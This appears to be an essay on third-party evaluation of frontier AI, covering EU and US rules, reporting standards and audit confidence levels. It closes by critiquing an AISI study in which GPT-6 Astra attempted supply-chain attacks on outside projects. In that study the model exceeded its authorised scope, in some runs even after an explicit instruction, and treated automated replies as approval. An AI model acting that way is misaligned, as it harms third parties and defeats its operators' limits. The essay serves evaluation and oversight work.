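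The detailed rules are in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's page on the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for:

- access through the ordinary programming interface, or internal access
- the source code and the model's weights
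- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have

The Commission can also set minimum speeds for access, so that a developer can't formally grant access that is too slow for a real test. These terms are much stronger than outside evaluators usually get, but only the Commission and the experts it appoints have these powers. An evaluator working for the developer still depends on its contract, and even the Commission may ask only for access appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

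The Commission may require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This keeps the developer from seeing the test questions, but it also prevents anyone from checking the evaluators' archive against the developer's logs. It is therefore more important to have a list of planned runs timestamped in advance.

Finding experts may be harder than getting access. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as any contracts the expert has had with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have worked under agreements with leading developers in 2026. The regulation doesn't exclude them for that, but a developer could raise the contracts as an objection. If the Commission took a strict view of such contracts, it would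 lose many of the people who know best how to run these tests.

If the Commission finds a likely infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, it may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. A developer that hears nothing from the Commission is free to release its model.

### How long the records last

Signatories of the Code must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its safeguards and their evaluations, including the results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must provide these records to the AI Office on request. They must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the documentation, whichever is later.

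A description of an evaluation contains much less information than a provenance record. The Code's retention rule doesn't mention transcripts, the tested checkpoint or the image of the test computers, so a developer could keep a careful summary for ten years and delete everything needed to check it. Giving the AI Office the data and code is only one of several ways the developer could demonstrate reproducibility.

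The time limit for fines gives both sides a reason to keep more. The Commission has five years to fine a developer, counted from the day the conduct ended. Each step in an investigation, such as a request for access, restarts the five years, up to ten years in total, excluding time the case spends in court. Transcripts could therefore matter as evidence a decade after the test. Because the Code binds the developer but not the evaluator, their contract should specify who keeps the transcripts for that long and who pays.

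### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by reporting that no third party took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

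*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind this design. Lawmakers may lock in ineffective rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore requires companies to produce evidence that lawmakers can use when writing later laws. The report describes it as a first step and recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach.

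Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report before deploying a new model, and have an independent audit every year starting in 2028. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that the law covers auditors' access and the retention and publication of audit results. But the audits are annual rather than tied to each release, so a model released just after one audit could be in use for most of a year before the next.

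California's two laws of September 2026 regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire them. SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for "independent verification organisations". AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars unregistered people from offering or carrying out AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, so its lawmakers may consider a bill in early 2027.

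Who must join the registry also depends on how the state defines "audit". The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the registered auditors as people who assess AI for compliance with state law. A team that measures how well a model can hack may not be checking compliance at all. If the state defines "audit" narrowly, the organisations that do most of the dangerous-capability testing might not have to register for that work.

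The same announcement, on 18 November, presented recommendations for a much stronger system. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would have to give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the verifiers' licences, and that the report suggests considering whether officials, rather than companies, should assign the evaluations.

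None of this is legally binding yet. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Federal and British arrangements

No federal law in the United States requires outside testing of frontier models. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) pointed out in May that the government's own testing centre works through voluntary agreements with developers. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary, so a company could fail to appoint the promised auditor or evaluator without breaking the law. The proposed Frontier Act would require testing under federal law, but in early autumn it was still waiting for a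 committee vote.

The federal government may also weaken state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened some states' broadband funding (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). States had still enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July.

As of autumn 2026, the United Kingdom had no law requiring developers to submit frontier models for testing, and its AI Security Institute gets access by agreement. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the British technology ministry (DSIT), aims to help a private market for such checks grow.

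| Rules, as of December 2026 | Publish | Outside check | Test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No duty to publish test results | The Commission may evaluate a model | Developers must evaluate, but can do so in-house |
| EU Code (signatories only) | Summaries, where needed to limit systemic risk | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Full risk assessment before the model goes on the market |
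| California SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | Safety framework and reports on new models | No duty to hire an auditor | No prescribed test |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework and reports on new models | Annual independent audit from 2028 | A report before deployment, but the audit may come later |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No duty on developers | Standards and a registry for auditors | None |
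| White House accord | Nothing binding | A promise to work with an auditor or evaluator | Nothing binding |

### Whether testing should be compulsory

The main argument for requiring outside evaluation is that developers otherwise choose its terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests the companies ran themselves or on assessors they selected. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, holds that the choice of outside assessments depends on circumstances, such as how close a model is to a dangerous threshold and what expertise the company already has. Those considerations are sensible, but an outsider should check the distance to the threshold, because a developer that overestimates it will underestimate how much outside testing it needs.

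The choice also affects what evaluators are willing to write. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her they needed to be careful because they wanted companies to "let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

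Opponents of compulsory testing can argue that the science is immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want remain notoriously difficult to build, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. If a law names a specific test, developers can soon be required to use a bad one. If a legislature had made SWE-bench Verified compulsory in 2025, developers would still have had to report scores on it after OpenAI abandoned it as faulty.

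Compulsory testing can also become a formality. The same organisation's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public, presumably because a company can point to its certificate when something goes wrong. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote the paper, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

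Bauer-Kahan also worries about tests for show, but she sees them as a danger of the voluntary system and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. She and O'Shaughnessy may both be right, because they have different companies in mind. A company that already invites thorough evaluation may become less open once lawyers treat it as a compliance matter. But a legal minimum would improve the practices of a company that allows only three days of testing and blocks awkward findings, since it is not very open to begin with.

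People on both sides compare AI auditing with finance, where outside checks have a mixed record. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such audits, cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books, as proof that auditors have reputations to lose. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists points to the bond-rating agencies before the 2008 crash, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. An auditor's reputation suffers only if its mistakes become public. That may seldom happen with AI evaluations, because the transcripts are often secret and a missed danger may never lead to a visible accident.

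Siegel-Singh therefore proposes that companies and governments pool the money that pays evaluators, an idea Jefferson Public Radio says Anthropic also supports. California's suggestion that officials assign the evaluations goes further, because developers would no longer choose their evaluators. It would also make the state responsible for knowing who is competent to test for particular risks, such as biological ones.

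The objection that the science is immature is strongest against laws that prescribe a benchmark or a pass mark, and much weaker against a requirement to give evaluators the same access as the developer's own testers, allow them 20 working days, keep the transcripts and let them report to the regulator without the developer's approval. Those conditions would have been as useful for the tests of 2024 as for today's. They would also produce evidence that could lead to better methods, as SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for better policy.

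Even under such a law, the regulator would find it hard to judge whether a developer had tested a model well enough. The Code requires "state-of-the-art" elicitation rather than a fixed method, so the requirement can keep up with the field. But to prove a breach, the AI Office would have to show that a better method existed at the time and that the developer should have used it. That takes staff who can run the test themselves. Without them, a regulator can confirm that an evaluation took place, that it lasted 20 days and that records were kept, but can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the capability or that the test failed to elicit it.

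## Writing the report, and judging a report written by others

A regulator whose staff can't run a test has to judge it from the evaluator's report. The staff can do this if the report connects the claim, the evidence for it, the checks on that evidence and the conclusion. If the report separates them, a reader may learn on page 2 that the model scored 57% and only on page 40 that some of its successes came from shortcuts.

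### Finding the weakest step

After the audit, the invented hacking test had 306 successes in 600 attempts, a main score of 51.0%. The developer had to add safeguards.

The reader can find the weakest step by asking what error would change the decision. The plan requires safeguards unless the score is below about 43%, so about 48 of the 306 remaining successes would have to be false. A second reading of the transcripts of those 306 successes could settle whether that many are. A token budget that was too small does not undermine this decision, because a larger one would probably have raised the score.

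If the model had scored 25% and the developer had released it without safeguards, the budget would be one of the first things to check, and a few undetected shortcuts would hardly matter. Because the same fault can undermine one conclusion without affecting another, an evaluator should write beside each check which way the fault it looks for would move the score and whether that could reverse the decision.

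### What the report has to contain

| Item | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model succeeds in at least 50% of attempts at multi-step security tasks of this kind |
| Tasks | 120 tasks, with the source, the range of difficulty and one example |
| System tested | Final checkpoint, reduced-refusal version B, outside filters off |
| Budget | Five attempts at each task, up to 50 million tokens per attempt |
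| Elicitation | Harness chosen on 40 separate tuning tasks, with the number of harnesses tried |
| Validity checks | 36 shortcuts, 24 refusals and 30 attempts at unsolvable tasks, which moved the score from 57.0% to 51.0% |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of about 44% to 58%, and a second score of 66.0% if the 90 unrepeatable attempts count as successes |
| Deviations from the plan | The plan did not mention unsolvable tasks, so the team added a score of 53.7% without them |
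| Terms of access | The developer paid a fixed fee, saw a draft and could not block publication. Access ended before the team could repeat the 90 attempts |
| Disagreements | The developer considers ten of the shortcuts legitimate, which would give 52.7% |

A deviation can change what a report can claim even when it doesn't change the score. In December 2026, AISI reported a test on a simulated company network with strong defences. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short. An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. A reader who prefers to count that run as a failure can work out that the result would be 11 of 12.

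AISI also disclosed that a configuration mistake had given the models more access to internal systems than it intended, so they started in the position of an attacker who had already broken in. The disclosure doesn't change the success rate, but readers now know that the result is evidence about taking over a network from within, and much weaker evidence about breaking in.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further conditions, including disabled safeguards and no security staff to respond. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A reader can tell from the price alone that many attackers could afford such a run.

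### Three proposals for reporting

Three recent proposals cover parts of this list. They differ mainly because their writers had different documents in mind.

| | OpenAI's list, May 2026 | STREAM, August 2025 | NIST's draft, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | A developer whose models outsiders test | Researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford, and one independent | Two authors, for NIST |
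| Subject | Third-party evaluations of capabilities and safeguards | Chemical and biological benchmarks in a developer's model report | Public documentation of models and datasets |
| Form | Six items | 28 criteria, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1 | Templates and guidance |
| Status | A company's recommendation | Version 1 of a voluntary standard | First public draft |

OpenAI asks for the claim, the content of the evaluation, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. Some of these disclosures can work against OpenAI, because reporting weak elicitation or a small budget tends to make a model look more dangerous. But all six items describe the evaluator's work, and none covers what the developer did, such as which access it refused, what it paid or which passages it asked the evaluator to remove. The list also omits statistical uncertainty and departures from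 a plan.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* fills some of those gaps. Developers must report an uncertainty measure and the number of runs, and either compare the model with human experts or explain why they didn't. They must also state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and any notable disagreements about them. Everything has to be in one document, so a human comparison published in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count if the model report leaves it out.

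STREAM has no separate criterion for contamination, shortcuts or a model's awareness of being tested. This is a smaller problem for tests that use written biology questions than for tests of an agent with a command line. The score also measures only the reporting, so a developer could run a badly designed test, describe every flaw and get full marks. STREAM warns against using it to judge whether a model is safe.

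Reporting standards also need testing. STREAM's writers had five people use it to score two recent model reports, then clarified its wording before publication. Tom Reed, one of those writers, and two co-authors later compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). All three reports came out before STREAM, so a missing item shows a gap in reporting practice rather than a broken commitment.

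NIST's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is meant to make descriptions of models and datasets comparable. This could help an evaluator identify the tested system, but the document's subject is broader than a single test. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST took comments until 16 September. After further rounds, it plans to give the text to a standards organisation, which could develop it into a voluntary standard.

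A team can take the items on the harness and validity from OpenAI, and those on uncertainty and disagreement from STREAM. It will also have to report the terms of access and any deviations from its own plan, on which both sources offer little guidance.

### How much confidence an audit warrants

Even a complete report on a model may depend on facts that only the company could supply. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much the auditors had to take on trust.

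| Level | What it requires | Confidence it warrants |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The conclusions about those systems hold if the company's information is accurate and complete |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the company | More, and about the company as well as its systems, though a determined company could still mislead the auditors |
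| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems, processes and risks | High, but short of excluding serious deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deception | The auditors can rule out deception by the company that would matter to the result |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so a company that advertises an AAL-4 audit today would need to explain how the audit was possible.

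The invented hacking test has no AAL because nobody examined the company's claims or practices, though it could be part of an AAL-1 audit. Even AAL-4 is about whether the company deceived the auditors, so a test with badly chosen tasks would still be a poor measurement at that level.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to state the assumptions they rest on and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. In the example, the report might say that its conclusion no longer applies once the developer retrains the model or gives it much better hacking tools. Without such a condition, a developer can keep citing a result after changing the system that was tested.

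Readers need to check what a report means by "audit", because definitions differ. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow their terms from accounting. They use "audit" for an examination of outcomes and "assurance" for one that also covers the processes behind them. Brundage and colleagues' "audit" includes much of what Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues call assurance. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues' report template includes recommendations for improvement, which an evaluation alone often lacks. They tried it on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing help, so its value for a frontier developer is unproven.

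### A public version and a restricted one

Brundage and colleagues would publish a summarised or redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. For a hacking test, the split could look like this:

| Public version | Restricted version |
|---|---|
| The claim, the decision rule and the conclusion | The same, word for word |
| Types of task, with one harmless example | All tasks and reference solutions |
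| Results for each task, under neutral numbers | The same results, linked to transcripts |
| How many attempts the audit reclassified, and why | The transcripts and the reviewers' labels |
| The kind and amount of elicitation | Prompts and methods that defeat safeguards |
| A numbered list of redactions | The removed text, under the same numbers |

The public and restricted versions of the report should reach the same conclusion. If the restricted evidence makes the evaluator more worried, the evaluator has to say so in the public version, even if they can't explain the reason there.

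A redaction mark can describe what was removed, whereas a black bar shows only that something is missing. STREAM's example of a redacted answer gives the content and approximate length of the removed text, such as four steps of a laboratory protocol, about 600 words. An evaluator can add the reason for the removal, who asked for it, who has seen the original and which finding depends on the removed text. An invented mark might read: "Removed at the evaluator's choice: transcripts of two successful attacks, about 90 pages, containing working attack code. Finding 3 relies on them. The regulator holds them."

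A reader learns from that mark that finding 3 rests on direct evidence that somebody else can inspect. The finding would deserve much less trust if the mark hiding its support instead read, "Removed at the developer's request: one interview. Finding 3 relies on it. Nobody outside the company has checked the account."

STREAM doesn't penalise a developer for withholding hazardous details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and the report includes a statement from that body. The statement should say whether the body only received the details, read them, or also agreed with the developer's interpretation.

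A redaction mark can itself reveal sensitive information. For example, attackers who read the label "Method for defeating the biology filter" learn that such a method exists. The evaluator can use a broader label, such as "safeguard testing", and still state how much was withheld and who holds it.

### Judging AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that the target uses. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's model would do this to outsiders while working on a hacking exercise. This type of misconduct had recently caused real incidents, including one in UK AISI's own tests. The institute released the report on 28 September 2026, according to its list of publications.

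Each model started partway through a difficult exercise in which everything tried so far had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so the tested model could not reach any real systems. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none.

| Item | What the report discloses | What it leaves out |
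|---|---|---|
| Claim | Astra may attempt actions that cause real harm, perhaps more often than earlier OpenAI models | Which result would have changed that conclusion |
| Tasks | How AISI produced 100 scenarios, with five starting points in full | Results for each scenario |
| System tested | Highest reasoning effort unless noted, cyber classifiers off | The exact checkpoint and the dates of the runs |
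| Budget | Five runs per scenario, up to 200 turns | Tokens and cost |
| Elicitation | The starting summaries, the automated replies and the main simulating model | How often the simulating model rewound a run |
| Validity checks | Model graders that people checked, and a long discussion of simulation awareness | The graders' error rates |
| Uncertainty | A warning that longer runs might give higher rates | Confidence intervals |
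| Deviations | Changes that AISI made after early tests | A plan fixed beforehand |
| Terms of access | Access to Astra's full written reasoning | Whether OpenAI could review or edit the text |
| Disagreements | None | OpenAI's contrary findings |

The 29% counts attempts to deliver the code, even if the simulated maintainer (the person in charge of the outside project) blocked them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that the model "completed" an attack in 29.2% of runs. AISI's phrase, "complete unsanctioned supply-chain attacks", also suggests that the attacks succeeded, but its report doesn't say how many attempts did.

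The 29% figure also doesn't predict how often Astra would behave this way in ordinary use. AISI's instructions for generating the scenarios described which situations were likely to elicit the behaviour, so all 100 are biased towards eliciting it. AISI set aside the ten that had elicited it most in early tests for closer study. It's unclear whether the 29% includes those ten, but it makes little difference. Astra completed the behaviour in 26 of 50 runs on them, so the rate over all 100 scenarios would be about 29% if the figure includes them and 31% or 32% if it doesn't.

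The gap between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models ran all 100 scenarios five times, and we make the most cautious assumption, that the five runs of a scenario always end the same way, the 23-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 0% for GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence, because AISI tested that model on a smaller set and doesn't give its size. If the model made no attacks in 20 independent runs, for example, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, more than double Sol's.

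Two details of the method could have affected the rates. First, the simulating model could return to an earlier point and try a different approach, which gives the tested model another chance to misbehave. AISI says this happened occasionally, for instance to repair a mistake in the simulation. Second, the grading is hard to reconstruct. According to the method section, language models did all the grading behind the results, with human checks, but according to the main chart's caption, people classified the stages by hand afterwards. Both can be true, but a reader can't tell whether a model or a person decided that a given run had reached the last stage.

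### Was the model disobeying?

For the main result, Souly and colleagues go a little too far in calling the behaviour a clear violation of the exercise's scope, and therefore a failure to follow instructions whether or not the model thought the targets were real. The standard instructions named certain networks as in scope and didn't mention the public internet. When AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, attacks on the ten most provoking scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

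Much of the behaviour on those scenarios therefore depended on a gap in the wording. The four remaining attacks are serious, and they are the report's best evidence of disobedience, because the instruction was unambiguous. The rate of 4 in 49 is imprecise. Its exact interval is about 2% to 20% even assuming the runs were independent, which is doubtful because they share ten scenarios. AISI doesn't explain what happened to the fiftieth run. The news headline's phrase "despite being told not to" describes these four runs much better than it describes the 29%.

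The harness also contributed. On the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. The reply was always an automated message to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. AISI reports this openly and notes that such messages are standard in agent tests, but no run tested how Astra responds when permission is refused.

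Simulation awareness is the limitation AISI takes most seriously. It may have made the model look worse here, since Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying that the target wasn't real. AISI thinks this may explain part of the rise from Sol to Astra. AISI still has good reasons for concern, because Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the flaws it claimed to see in the simulation did not exist. In one case it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted 63 characters. Astra's claim that a target wasn't real may therefore have been an excuse for the attack rather than its cause. The report would be stronger if it gave a count of these claims beside the attack rate for each of the three models.

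OpenAI, by contrast, reports in its system card that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, quotes another OpenAI result, in which Sol exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket adds that the launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card described them.

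Both sets of results could be right. A model may behave better in everyday coding but worse in the rare case where it is stuck on a hacking exercise and can reach the internet. AISI's report doesn't discuss the conflict, so a reader who sees only one of the two documents will think the matter is more settled than it is.

### What a regulator should ask next

The report is good evidence that Astra, without its outside safeguards, sometimes attacks third parties in simulations of this kind, and that it did so more often than Sol. It is weak evidence about why, and AISI doesn't claim to have measured the rate in real use. A regulator could ask for the following, starting with what costs least:

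1. The number of runs and attacks for each scenario and each model, under neutral scenario numbers. This reveals nothing hazardous and would allow proper intervals.
2. The checkpoint and date of each batch of runs, OpenAI's rights over the text, and the reason for the missing run.
3. A log of every rewind, and a blind regrading of a random sample of transcripts by people.
4. The explicit scope sentence in all 100 scenarios, and a version in which the operator refuses permission.
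5. The same scenarios with the released product's safeguards on. AISI expects them to block much of the behaviour, but the report contains no measurement of that.
6. An exchange of tests, in which AISI runs OpenAI's scenarios and OpenAI runs AISI's, with the same graders for both.

The fifth request matters most for a decision about the product, because customers get the model with its safeguards. The sixth would help resolve the disagreement. If the same graders find that Astra stays in scope in OpenAI's scenarios but goes out of scope in AISI's, the scenarios explain the difference, and the regulator can ask which set is closer to the work customers will give the model.
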